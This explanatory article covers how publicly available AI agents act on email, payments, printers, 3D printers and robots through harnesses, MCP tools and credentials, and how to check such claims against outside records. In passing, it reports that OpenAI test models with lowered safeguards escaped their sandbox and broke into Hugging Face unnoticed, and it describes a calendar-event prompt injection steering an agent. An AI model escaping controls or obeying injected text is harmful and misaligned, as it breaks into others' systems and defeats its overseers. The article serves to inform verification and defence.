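# Can publicly available AI agents reach printers, money and machines, and how is a claim that one did so checked?

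## What counts as access to a real system?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, carrying out the actions specified in the model's output. People use agents to write code, answer mail, update sales records and buy things. Publicly available agents can reach printers, payment services, machines and business software wherever someone has connected them. For example, a user may link a mailbox to an assistant, a company may give an agent a login to its customer records, or a developer may write code that passes a page to a printer. What "ChatGPT" or "Claude" can reach depends on the product, the account and the settings, so one person may be able to send invoices with a model while another who pays for the same model can't use it to send an email.

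The way to settle a claim that an agent operated or broke into a system is to check records outside the agent, such as the mail server's log, the bank's statement or the page in the printer tray. The agent's own account is not enough because it is text that a model wrote, and the company running the agent may not know what happened either. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was not aware of the break-in while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI (2026) worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of what the models had done on its own network and on Hugging Face's.

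### One email, step by step

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is the ordinary computer code around the model. The harness builds the text that the model receives, reads what the model writes, calls outside tools and tracks the task's progress.

1. The harness sends the model a prompt. The prompt holds the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. One of them, send_email, takes a recipient and a text.
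2. The model writes its output. Instead of an answer it produces a short structured text with the name send_email, Bob's address and the message. This is a tool call. No email exists yet.
3. The harness reads the tool call and runs its own send_email function. The function contacts the mail service and presents a credential, meaning a password, key or token that the service accepts as proof of permission.
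4. The mail service checks the credential and the address, and replies with an acceptance or an error.
5. The harness adds that reply to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The model then produces either another tool call or a closing message to the user, for instance that it has emailed Bob.

OpenAI's guide for developers, *Function calling*, describes the same sequence, and its examples include a send_email function. The loop ends when the model's output contains no further tool call. An agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent by one of its engineers.

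In all of this the model only produces text. It "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it; the developer's code, or in some cases Anthropic's servers, runs the operation. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of agent designs, writes the loop as a set of formulas. Three of them matter here, in simplified notation:

$$p_t = \text{Model}(o_t, m_t), \qquad a_t = \text{Check}(p_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = \text{Run}(a_t, E_t)$$

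At step $t$, the model proposes an action $p_t$ based on what the agent has just observed ($o_t$) and what it has stored ($m_t$). A set of checks turns the proposal into an action $a_t$ that may go ahead. The tools then carry out $a_t$, which changes the environment from $E_t$ to $E_{t+1}$. The environment changes only at this last stage, which doesn't involve the model.

The model also does not see the code behind a tool. According to Anthropic, it receives only the description the developer wrote and the result the developer's code returned. If a send_email function sent nothing but returned the word "sent", the model's closing message could therefore be exactly the same as if the function had worked.

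It also matters whose computer runs the tool. Anthropic says most tool use goes through functions that customers write and run themselves. For common jobs such as running shell commands or controlling a desktop or browser, Anthropic publishes the request format, but the customer's software still carries out the request. Web search and some code execution run on Anthropic's own servers, and several searches may finish before the customer's program receives anything. So the customer, the AI company or both may hold records of an action, in addition to any kept by the receiving system.

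A model without tools has no access in any of these senses. It can only list the steps for the user to carry out. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user as becoming the model's hands. Someone who resets a router by following a chatbot's instructions has operated the router themselves.

### APIs and the Model Context Protocol

The send_email function usually reaches the mail service through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Each service's API has its own names and rules, so for years developers had to write a separate connection for every pairing of an agent with a service.

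Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to remove that work. It is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The owner of a service, or any volunteer, writes one MCP server, a small program that offers the service's functions in a standard form. Any AI application that follows the standard can then list and call those functions. *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Olvera, 2025) describes Claude using MCP to read and answer email, create calendar events and connect to the payment processor Stripe. MCP was originally meant only to let Claude's desktop app open local files and use simple tools.

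The standard has since spread across the industry. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the software kits developers use to build on it are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year. Automated systems account for many of these downloads, fetching the same code repeatedly. The figure therefore measures developers' interest and is little evidence of how many mailboxes or machines are connected, or how often agents use them.

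### Five conditions for an action

Any action by an agent on an outside system needs five things, and the lack of one is enough to stop it.

| Condition | In the email example | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A network route | The harness's computer can reach the mail service | A firewall blocks outgoing traffic, or the target sits on an office network that an agent in the cloud cannot reach |
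| An interface | The service has an API and the harness has a tool that uses it | The service offers no API, or nobody has installed the tool |
| A credential | The harness holds a token for the user's mailbox | The user never linked the account, or the token has expired or allows reading only |
| Execution by the harness | The harness runs the send function | A rule blocks the call, the user refuses to approve it, or the program crashes |
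| Acceptance by the receiving system | The mail service takes the message | The service rejects the address, or the account has reached its sending limit |

Claims about the network route often rest on the word "sandbox", a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching systems in real use. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the sandbox applies only to Codex's own tool for running shell commands. Bolin points out that tools a user adds through MCP servers run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. A sandboxed agent can therefore still have access to someone's calendar through one of these tools.

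A missing API is less of an obstacle than it was, because some agents can use a browser or desktop as a person does, by looking at images of the screen, clicking and typing. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an open-source browser tool that also manages cookies and session tokens, the small files and codes that websites use to recognise someone who has already logged in. An agent using such a browser may have a valid credential even if nobody typed a password for it.

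MCP was late to add a way of checking credentials. A maintainer of its Python components told Olvera in 2025 that the protocol's designers could have been more deliberate about authentication, and that many servers were behind in adding it. The July 2026 version tightened the rules on authorisation. If a system requires no credential, any person or agent with a route to it and an interface can use it.

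Whether the harness executes a call depends on how it was built and configured. In its current specification, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and it leaves the design of the approval step to each application. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project wrote in March that developers of autonomous agents tend to treat confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxing, while large companies want more information on which to base approvals.

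Acceptance differs from the other four conditions because it happens in the receiving system. The harness matches each tool call to its result by an identifier, and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a flag that the harness uses to mark a result as an error. A transcript, the agent-side record of messages, tool calls and tool results, will therefore usually show whether the harness received a refusal. It cannot show what the receiving system did after it replied. For example, a mail service may accept a message and fail to deliver it an hour later. Only a system log, the record that the receiving system or a third party such as a bank keeps, can show what happened after the reply.

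An action can meet all five conditions and still be wrong. When Olvera asked Claude to schedule a dinner with colleagues, Claude had real access to the calendar but got the start time wrong twice.

### Reading, changing, and whose permission

An agent reads a system when it retrieves information without altering anything, and changes it when it sends, deletes, pays or switches something on. Xu considers read-only queries low-risk but considers writes, software deployments and payments high-risk because they may be impossible to undo, and recommends extra checks or human confirmation for them.

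The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server's developer label a tool as read-only, as destructive, or as one that reaches outside parties. An unlabelled tool is assumed to be able to change things, destroy them and reach outsiders. But the labels are only hints. The MCP project warns that a server can mark a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. Anyone who needs a guarantee should get it from network controls or a sandbox. The code-hosting company GitHub offers a read-only mode for its own server, and about 17% of users turn it on. A read-only label is therefore poor evidence that an agent could only read data, and much weaker than a credential that the receiving system itself restricts to reading.

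Access also differs by permission. Granted access is given to the agent by the system's owner or a user entitled to it. Obtained access is what the agent or its operator gets without the owner's permission. The email to Bob used granted access. If an agent finds a password in a file and, without being asked, uses it to log in to a system whose owner never let it in, that is obtained access, even if the agent was allowed to open the file.

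An agent can use access that the user granted to take actions the user did not approve. Language models follow instructions that they find in text, and they cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those that a stranger has placed in a web page, an email or a calendar entry. The MCP project cites a demonstration in which researchers used the description of a calendar event to steer an agent that also had a tool for running code. In such a case the stranger needs no credentials, because the agent acts with those the user gave it. Reading can also lead to changes in a system, since the agent only had to read the event to be steered.

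A live system is one in real use, whose changes affect people outside a test. In a sandbox, the mail service may be a dummy and the people named may be invented. The model sees only the tool's description and its result, so a transcript may look the same whether the agent used the real service or a careful dummy. An agent can also reach live systems during what its operator meant to be a test. OpenAI ran its July evaluations in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the models got around the controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

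### Products on sale and models in the laboratory

The "OpenAI model" in a headline about a break-in at a company may not be one that subscribers can use. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident primarily to an internal-only research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and says the models were running with reduced safeguards. The company told Fortune (2026) that none of the models that exploited Hugging Face was intended for public release. Safeguards here include training a model to refuse certain requests and filters that block dangerous ones. Laboratories deliberately lower them in some tests to find out what a model could do without them.

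Much of the public evidence on break-ins comes from such conditions. It is good evidence of what a model of that scale did when its safeguards were lowered and it was given a hacking task. It is weak evidence of what a customer can do with the product on sale, because the model, the safeguards and the task all differ. It also does not prove that customers will be unable to break into systems, because a company can release a similar model later and safeguards can fail.

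The product name in a claim such as "Codex did it" does not identify the model, because Codex is an open-source harness that users can connect to any model service with a compatible interface. A developer who buys access to a public model can also run it in their own harness, with tools and credentials that the vendor's consumer app lacks, so the model can do things that the app does not allow.

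## What can agents on public sale reach?

Subscribers give an agent access to their accounts and files by signing in to a website, connecting an account, or letting the agent work on their own computer. The makers' help pages explain what each step lets the agent reach and when it has to ask permission. Those pages are good evidence of how a company designed its product, but they can't show how often the safeguards work.

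The agents on public sale also change quickly. OpenAI folded an earlier agent, Operator, into ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now opens with a notice that this product is no longer available either. OpenAI launched its replacement, ChatGPT Work, on 9 July 2026 with the post *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). A new claim about ChatGPT agent therefore has at least the product's name wrong. Older claims may be hard to check from a company's own records, because the compliance log that OpenAI offered to business customers included conversations with ChatGPT agent but not its individual actions.

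### ChatGPT's cloud browser and connected apps

ChatGPT Work can use a browser that runs on a computer in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms, and it keeps working after the user closes their laptop. OpenAI suggests using it for tasks such as finding an appointment at a vehicle licensing office and updating records in accounting software. The cloud browser is available on paid plans other than Go, OpenAI's cheaper subscription. At launch, people with free accounts could use ChatGPT Work only through the desktop app, according to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*.

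The cloud browser starts without any of the user's logins, since it does not share cookies, saved passwords or open tabs with the browser on the user's device. When the agent reaches a supported sign-in page, it pauses and shows the user a form. The password goes straight to the cloud browser and is not shown to the model. The session stays open until it expires or the user clears it, so if the user signs in to a utility account to compare tariffs, the agent can still use that account in later tasks.

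OpenAI describes two separate confirmations. By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens each new website, though the user can let it approve sites that look safe or, against OpenAI's advice, allow all of them. The second confirmation covers actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a booking or a payment. Allowing a website does not switch off this second confirmation.

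The second check is harder to get right. Checking a website's address against a list is simple, but the software that carries out clicks handles one that pays for something like any other, so the check has to work out from the page what the click will do. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT "is designed to request confirmation" in such cases, and that its safeguards do not remove every risk.

Websites can also block the cloud browser, even from pages that open normally on the user's laptop. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* found that the browser worked best on a mobile device and with simple login systems. A failed attempt may therefore reflect the website's rules more than the model's ability.

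Connected apps are the other way into an account. The user authorises ChatGPT to use a service such as Gmail through an API, so the agent doesn't have to click through web pages. At launch the directory for ChatGPT Work included Gmail, Outlook, Slack, Salesforce, GitHub and Dropbox, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work*. OpenAI recommends a connected app over the browser when both can do the job.

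OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four permission levels: always asking, reading without asking, taking low-risk actions without asking, and taking all supported actions without asking. Which levels a user sees depends on the account and the app. Actions such as sending an email, deleting a record or making a purchase may need extra review, and ChatGPT may refuse some requests without offering the user a choice. The levels only determine when ChatGPT asks. They can't expand what Gmail or Salesforce allows the account to do, and choosing a stricter level doesn't disconnect the account. An employer can also disable an app for its whole workspace.

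An agent that can't reach data one way may still be able to reach it another way. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of Google Drive. ChatGPT can reach a user's Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if the user supplies the login, or by running code if the user supplies an access token. A screenshot showing that the Drive app is disconnected rules out only the dedicated tool.

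### On the user's own computer

An agent on the user's own computer can often use their existing logins. Users of the ChatGPT desktop app can install one plugin that works in their regular Chrome browser, including on sites where they are already signed in, and another that operates desktop programs such as Spotify or a spreadsheet. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes settings for choosing which programs and websites ChatGPT may use. The desktop app also has its own browser, which keeps separate logins.

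Codex, the coding agent, starts with narrower access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, in the usual setup it can read files, and it can edit files and run commands inside the project folder. It needs the user's approval to edit anything elsewhere or run a command that uses the network. The computer's operating system enforces the limits on commands, so they do not depend on the model detecting a risky request. If the user turns the network on, an optional filter can restrict traffic to named websites. The filter also blocks local network addresses, such as an office printer's, unless the user makes an exception. With the network on and the filter off, outgoing access is unrestricted.

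When Codex runs in OpenAI's cloud, it works offline by default. The software can use the user's stored passwords and keys while it sets up the environment, but it deletes them before the agent starts work.

Users can remove nearly all of these restrictions. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes three built-in profiles for local use: read-only, write access within the project, and full access, which removes the sandbox. With full access and approval prompts turned off, Codex can run commands anywhere that the user's account on the computer can. A claim that "Codex changed a server" is therefore hard to judge without knowing which settings were on.

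On a Mac, Codex can also operate desktop programs through the screen. It asks before using each new program, and the user can tick "Always allow". According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, Codex can't operate terminal programs or itself, because that could get round its other restrictions, and it can't log in as the computer's administrator or approve security prompts. At launch, OpenAI did not offer the feature in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. Since May 2026, users have been able to start such work from a phone while the Mac is locked and its screen is off (MacRumors, *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked*, 2026), so Codex may be using a Mac even when nobody is at the desk and the screen is dark.

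Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a Chrome extension, which its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists for all paid plans. In manual mode, Claude asks before each action. But in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, the side panel starts in an automatic mode in which Claude screens its own actions and pauses only for some of them, according to *Using Claude in Chrome safely*. Claude can't open adult sites or known piracy sites, and it asks before opening financial sites, which Anthropic blocked altogether in the 2025 pilot.

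Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a settings file where users allow or block particular tools. Stein notes that the agent asks for review of riskier general-purpose tools, such as one that fetches data from websites, and also has a mode that skips permission checks.

| Product | Before the user adds access | What the user can add | Confirmations and blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work, cloud browser | Public websites, each after approval | Websites the user signs in to | Asks before payments, bookings and similar commitments; some websites refuse it |
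| ChatGPT, connected apps | Nothing | Mail, files and business records | Asks according to the permission level; refuses some actions |
| ChatGPT desktop app, computer and Chrome plugins | Nothing | Desktop programs, and Chrome with its existing logins | The user chooses which programs and websites it may use |
| Codex on the user's computer | The project folder, with the network off | The network, MCP tools, Mac programs | Asks before leaving the folder or using the network; can't log in as administrator |
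| Claude in Chrome | Nothing until the user installs the extension | Websites in the user's Chrome | Blocks adult and piracy sites; asks before financial sites |

In these products, "the user approved it" can mean that a person clicked "Allow" for that action, that they ticked "Always allow" months earlier, or that a second model approved it. Codex can send its approval requests to a reviewer agent, which refuses requests it rates as critical risks and approves low-risk and medium-risk ones where the policy allows. Codex can also log whether an approval came from the user or from the configuration, but the export of these logs is off by default.

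OpenAI warns that when an agent works through the user's own browser, websites may treat its clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's account. The website's log would then show that the account acted, but not whether a person or an agent was using it.

### What 177,436 published tools can do

Users can go well beyond these built-in features by adding MCP servers, which most large agent developers, including Google, support. Stein collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers to see what people were equipping agents to do. Developers created these tools between November 2024 and February 2026.

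Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and that at least one user had bookmarked, added servers from Smithery, an online registry, and checked the collection against two published lists for prominent omissions. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to remove documentation and unrelated code, and kept the servers whose descriptions clearly set out their tools, which left 19,388. The study therefore records what developers wrote about their tools, which may include functions that don't work.

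The same model then sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, for example by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools analyse data or help with planning. Action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's grouping 81% of the time.

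About half of the published tools only read data, and 36% are action tools. But when Stein weights the tools by downloads, action tools rise from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same study, gives the starting figure as 24%, a difference too small to affect the trend. Most of the increase came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Among servers published by registered companies, the rise was steeper, from 21% to 71%.

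The 65% in the action group includes running code in a sandbox and editing files on the user's own machine, which coding agents do routinely, so it should not be read as the share of agents' work that changes other people's systems. Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the published tools, and servers mainly for such work receive 90% of the downloads. Business management, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of the tools and about 5% of server downloads.

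Stein judged how much harm each action tool could do by matching it to an occupation and using a US Department of Labor survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people, or their employer's money and reputation. Most action tools matched medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the exception, with more tools for high-stakes occupations than the overall pattern would predict. The number of servers able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein also found servers for managing medication, filing taxes, navigating drones and drafting legal documents.

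These ratings apply to occupations, though, and a tool that a doctor might use is not always dangerous. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually handle the less risky parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. However, the study covers only public tools, and a hospital or bank that built a more powerful tool for its own staff would have little reason to publish it.

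### Why a published tool is not proof of use

A published tool provides only one of the five conditions for an action, the interface, and only after someone has installed it. Stein's usage figures measure installation.

Even that measure is indirect, because the download sites count servers and a server may hold many tools. Stein treats one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. In effect, the share of action tools in a given month is

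$$\text{Action share} = \frac{\sum_s d_s\,a_s}{\sum_s d_s\,n_s}$$

where $d_s$ is the number of downloads of server $s$, $a_s$ is the number of action tools on it and $n_s$ is the number of all its tools. Suppose that one server has nine action tools and one reading tool, that another has a single reading tool, and that people download each of them 100 times. The action share is then 900 out of 1,100, or 82%, even if nobody ever uses the first server for anything but reading. This matters in practice because the large browser-control servers drive much of the trend. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* counted 29 tools on the popular Playwright server, so an agent that installs it to look at one web page adds 29 uses to the total.

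The figures are also incomplete, because Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download data. Remote servers and the ready-made connectors in Claude's app need no download, so the study misses much of the access that ordinary subscribers use. Stein suggests that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. Stein also compared the downloads with Smithery's counts of use from the first eight months of 2025. IT tools made up 80% of use on Smithery and 90% of downloads, so software work does seem to dominate, though its exact share is uncertain.

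Some other figures measure use more directly. By late 2025, tool calling had grown to about 15% of all text processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, according to research that Stein cites. Stein also cites a survey of 306 people who build or run agents, in which 68% of those deploying agents typically let them take no more than ten steps before a person intervened. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that more than 5 million people were using Codex every week. None of these figures measures the proportion of runs in which an agent changed a live system outside the user's own computer.

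Installed tools also fail. Microsoft's team took servers from two registries and tried to start each one. They removed those that were empty, wouldn't start or duplicated others, which left 1,470. A model, GPT-4.1, then wrote a test plan that called every tool at least once. The team could only partly test many of the most popular servers because they connect to services that require a login.

GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 (59%) of the 5,983 results returned without an error flag described an error in their text. The count is rough, since a model made the judgement and poor test calls may have caused some of the failures. Even so, the lack of a flagged error in a transcript is weak evidence that the tool worked.

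### How often agents finish the task

An agent with working tools can still fail if it picks the wrong one or stops halfway. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated software company with 18,505 MCP tools. The company had its own copies of programs for project management, code hosting, file storage and chat. The researchers also connected it to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that firms rent to run their software, which supplied 16,837 of the tools.

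No model can take in that many tool descriptions at once, so the researchers gave each agent only two tools, one to search the catalogue and one to call what it found. The agent had to describe what it needed, choose from the results and fill in the arguments, which numbered more than five on average and as many as 39 for some Azure calls. A script then scored the outcome rather than the agent's closing message, with partial credit on the office tasks.

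On the office tasks, the researchers compared three arrangements across six models. The baseline was OpenHands, an open-source agent, working through a text-only browser. Agents given exactly the right tools for each task scored 13.79 percentage points higher on average and cost $2.29 (54%) less per task. Agents that had to search for the tools themselves scored 5.39 points above the baseline. GPT-5, the best at searching, did almost as well when it found its own tools as when the researchers picked them.

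Ten of the Azure tasks were simple, such as deleting a named resource or adding a label to one. The other seven were closer to an engineer's daily work, such as repairing a broken web application that relies on a database, a password store and several other services. Even the best models failed almost completely on the hardest of these. They misdiagnosed the fault, gave up on alternatives after a first fix failed, or carried out only part of the solution.

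Azure is a real service, but Esfandiarpoor and colleagues created the resources for each task and removed them afterwards, so a mistake affected nobody. Seven difficult tasks are too few for a reliable success rate, and companies have released much stronger models since GPT-5, so the study is better evidence of where agents go wrong than of how often they fail today.

In *The Last Mile to the Real World*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 46 tasks that were more commercial, including publishing web pages, messaging potential customers and reading invoices. They set each task's pass conditions before its first run. They ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, first on their own and then connected to heelo.dev, a platform the team had built.

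| Agent | Tasks completed alone | Tasks completed with heelo.dev | Average score alone | Average score with heelo.dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 9 of 46 | 39 of 46 | 28% | 90% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 9 of 46 | 35 of 46 | 25% | 83% |

The platform offers ready-made actions, each with an attached language model that operates it. An agent can ask in plain language for an email to be sent, and the attached model works out the details of the call. With these actions, Claude Code took 3.4 minutes and cost $0.80 per completed task, compared with 6.3 minutes and $1.24 without them.

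The models were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from what surrounded them, though it is less clear which part mattered. The connection gave the agents both new actions and help in using them, and an agent that can't send email will fail an email task however capable it is. Jin and colleagues also ran the comparison on their own platform's tasks, which match what it was built to do, and they have an interest in its success. The 9 out of 46 is therefore a poor estimate of what an agent could do for a user who had already connected the right accounts, and the 39 probably overstates how well it would do on tasks that user chose.

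An agent that can do a task may not succeed every time. Jin and colleagues cite results from τ²-Bench, a simulated customer service test in which agents have to follow a company's rules. In its airline section, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all four attempts on only half of the tasks. A video of an agent booking a flight is good evidence that an agent can do it, provided that the airline has the booking, but it gives little indication of whether the next attempt would succeed.

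## Can an agent print a page or operate a machine?

An agent can print a page if the computer that runs its tools can reach a printer. Developers have published several MCP servers for this purpose. *mcp-printer*, a page in Glama's online directory of such servers, describes one that works with Claude Desktop and Claude Code. It gives the agent one tool that lists the printers the computer can reach and another that prints a file or text.

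### One print job, from request to paper

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to write a three-page report and print two double-sided copies.

1. The agent writes the report and saves it as a PDF. The file on the disk is evidence that the document exists, but not that anyone printed it.
2. The model outputs a call to the print tool, with the file's location, the number of copies and the double-sided setting. The transcript records this request. If the model names no printer, the server picks the computer's default printer or the only one it finds, so the pages may come out in a room that nobody had in mind.
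3. The MCP server passes the file on. On a Mac or a Linux computer it can use CUPS, the software that manages the print queue, and on Windows it can use the system's own queue. It can also send the file straight to a printer on the same network through the Internet Printing Protocol (IPP), which most printers sold in the past ten years support. An entry in the computer's queue shows that the computer took the job, but the printer may be switched off.
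4. The printer accepts the job and reports its state. This record comes from outside the agent, which makes it better evidence than the transcript.
5. The printer marks the paper and stacks it in the tray. Someone has to look at the page to know whether it is legible.

The job state in step 4 can mislead. *IPP/1.1* (Sweet and McDonald, 2017), the printing standard, defines seven job states. A printer can attach a reason to any of them, and that reason often matters more than the state.

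| Reported state | What it can mean | Evidence that paper came out |
|---|---|---|
| Pending, or pending and held | The job is waiting to start | None |
| Processing | Software is converting the file, the job is queuing inside the device, or the device is printing | None, unless the reason is "job-printing" |
| Processing stopped | The job has halted, for example because the printer stopped | Weak: some sheets may be out |
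| Cancelled or aborted | A person or the system ended the job | Weak: some sheets may be out |
| Completed, with the reason "queued-in-device" | Software passed the job to a device that can't report back | None |
| Completed, with errors | The job ended, perhaps with a document missing | Partial |
| Completed, with a full sheet count | The printer marked and stacked every sheet | Strong, though the sheets may be illegible |

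"Completed" is supposed to mean that all the sheets are in the output tray. But the "printer" in IPP may be a program that forwards jobs to another device. If that device never sends any status back, the standard allows the program to report "completed" as long as it adds the reason "queued-in-device". A tool that passes on the state but drops the reason turns "sent, outcome unknown" into "completed", and the agent's closing message may then report a page that was never printed. If the connection has only failed for a moment, the program is supposed to report "unknown".

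A sheet count is more useful. For the report in the example, with each copy starting on a new sheet, the expected number is

$$\text{sheets} = \text{copies} \times \left\lceil \frac{\text{pages}}{2} \right\rceil = 2 \times \left\lceil \frac{3}{2} \right\rceil = 4$$

The Internet Printing Protocol (IPP) has one field for the number of sheets a job should need and another for the number the printer has marked and stacked so far. The first is an estimate for scheduling, so it doesn't show that any paper was printed. If the second reads 4, the printer has very probably fed four sheets. The standard recommends this second field but doesn't require it, so a cheap printer may not have it.

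The four stacked sheets could still be useless, because the standard's definition of "completed" doesn't cover what is on them. A printer with an empty ink cartridge can produce blank paper, and one that doesn't recognise the file's format may print pages of stray characters. The mcp-printer server sends files to network printers as they are, and its developer recommends PDF, JPEG and plain text because support for other formats varies. On Windows, the server can't override the driver's double-sided setting for a single job, so the same request could yield six single-sided sheets while the transcript still showed a double-sided order.

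The printer's record may not last long either. Sweet and McDonald recommend that printers keep a finished job in their history for at least 60 seconds, and let manufacturers decide how much longer to keep it. The required timestamps count seconds since the printer was last switched on, though many printers also give the date and time. If the job is missing from the history the next morning, that is little evidence that it was never printed.

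An agent often can't check the state of a print job. Neither of the two tools in mcp-printer follows a job after submission, so an agent may report that a document "has printed" based only on the reply to its request. Another server, described in Glama's *print mcp*, has a tool for checking a submitted job. PyPI, a directory of Python software, lists *MCP server for printer control via CUPS*, which has tools for checking printer status and cancelling jobs.

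### Why a chatbot in the cloud usually can't print at home

A chatbot that runs in a data centre normally has no network route to a printer in someone's home. It can create a PDF, but the user has to print it. If a person with a plain ChatGPT or Claude account and no connector says the chatbot printed a letter on their home printer, most likely they or someone else pressed Print.

A local agent, by contrast, works through the user's own computer. With mcp-printer installed, it can use every printer the user has already set up and compatible printers on the same network. It needs no new login if the computer can already print without one. The mcp-printer server also skips the usual check of a network printer's security certificate, because such printers issue their own. A printer's name in the transcript is therefore weak evidence of which device received the file.

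Users can also connect a cloud agent to a home printer. The server in Glama's *print mcp* listing runs on a Linux machine at home, and the user can open it to outside agents through Cloudflare, a company that relays internet traffic. The agent sends its request to the home server, which prints the page, and the printer itself stays off the internet. So the fact that a model runs in the cloud isn't enough to refute a claim that it used a home printer. It's more useful to check whether anyone had installed such a connection by the time of the alleged print.

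Businesses can connect their printers through a cloud service. Glama's *BizPrint MCP Server* describes a connector that sends a document to any printer in the company's BizPrint account and tracks the job's status. The directory lists receipts, shipping labels and packing slips as suggested uses. In each case, the business has granted access to its printers. Breaking into the server that manages an office's printers would give access to the office network through printing software, but would not be evidence that a page was printed.

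The developer of Glama's *MCP Printer Server* says people who write software with AI may want to review the files on paper, but none of these listings includes a count of the pages that agents print.

### Letters, faxes and 3D printers

An agent can print a letter without its own printer by using a print-and-post service. It sends a file and a postal address through the company's API, and the company prints and posts the letter. The agent needs an account with the company and a way to pay. An order number shows that the company accepted the order. The company's production record would show that the agent's request led to a printed letter, and the letter the recipient receives would be better evidence.

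Fax works similarly. Glama's directory lists connectors that let Claude, ChatGPT and the coding program Cursor send faxes to numbers in the United States and Canada, sometimes for free. The recipient's machine may print the fax, but many offices receive faxes as files, so a delivery report is evidence that the fax was sent but doesn't show that it was printed.

Agents usually operate 3D printers through the software that already controls them. *Plain-English control of your fleet, from any AI assistant*, a page from SimplyPrint, which sells such software, lists requests that users can make in ordinary language. They can approve queued items, order five copies of a part for the next day, or ask which printer could finish a job soonest. Glama also lists a server that lets Claude Code operate Bambu Lab printers over the local network, without a cloud service. Anyone who owns a compatible printer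 can use both.

The SimplyPrint requests affect different things. Asking how much plastic the workshop used this week only reads data. Deleting every file tagged "prototype" changes files but doesn't move a machine. One of the company's examples sets the remaining weight of a spool to 820 grams. This changes a number in the software, not the spool itself, so an agent could complete the request even if the spool were empty.

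Confirming that a 3D print succeeded also requires looking at the object. A part can come loose from the plate halfway through, and a printer without a suitable sensor will keep laying down plastic and may still report that it finished. Glama lists 1,187 downloads for one server that connects Claude to 3D-printer software, but this figure counts installations rather than finished objects.

### Home devices, drones and robots

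An agent needs the same five conditions to operate a smart lamp or thermostat as it does to use a printer, and checking that the command worked is similarly difficult. A thermostat may accept a target of 21 degrees while the boiler is broken, so the log shows a successful command but the room stays cold. A reading from a separate thermometer would show whether the room had warmed up.

Stein's collection includes tools for steering and navigating drones. Checking a claim that an agent flew a drone requires the drone's own flight log or footage that someone can match to the agent's commands.

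The most detailed public test with a mobile robot comes from Anthropic. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the first round, in which eight Anthropic staff members without robotics expertise tried to program four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. Only one of the two teams could use Claude, and that team got further and took about half as long. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best available model at the time, couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

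*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports on the second round, in which Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the same tasks without a human team. A researcher plugged a laptop running Claude Code into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. The model ran through the tasks three times, and the times below for the five tasks are averages over those runs.

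| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| All five tasks in the comparison | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Code written | 1,136 lines | 10,309 lines | 1,045 lines |

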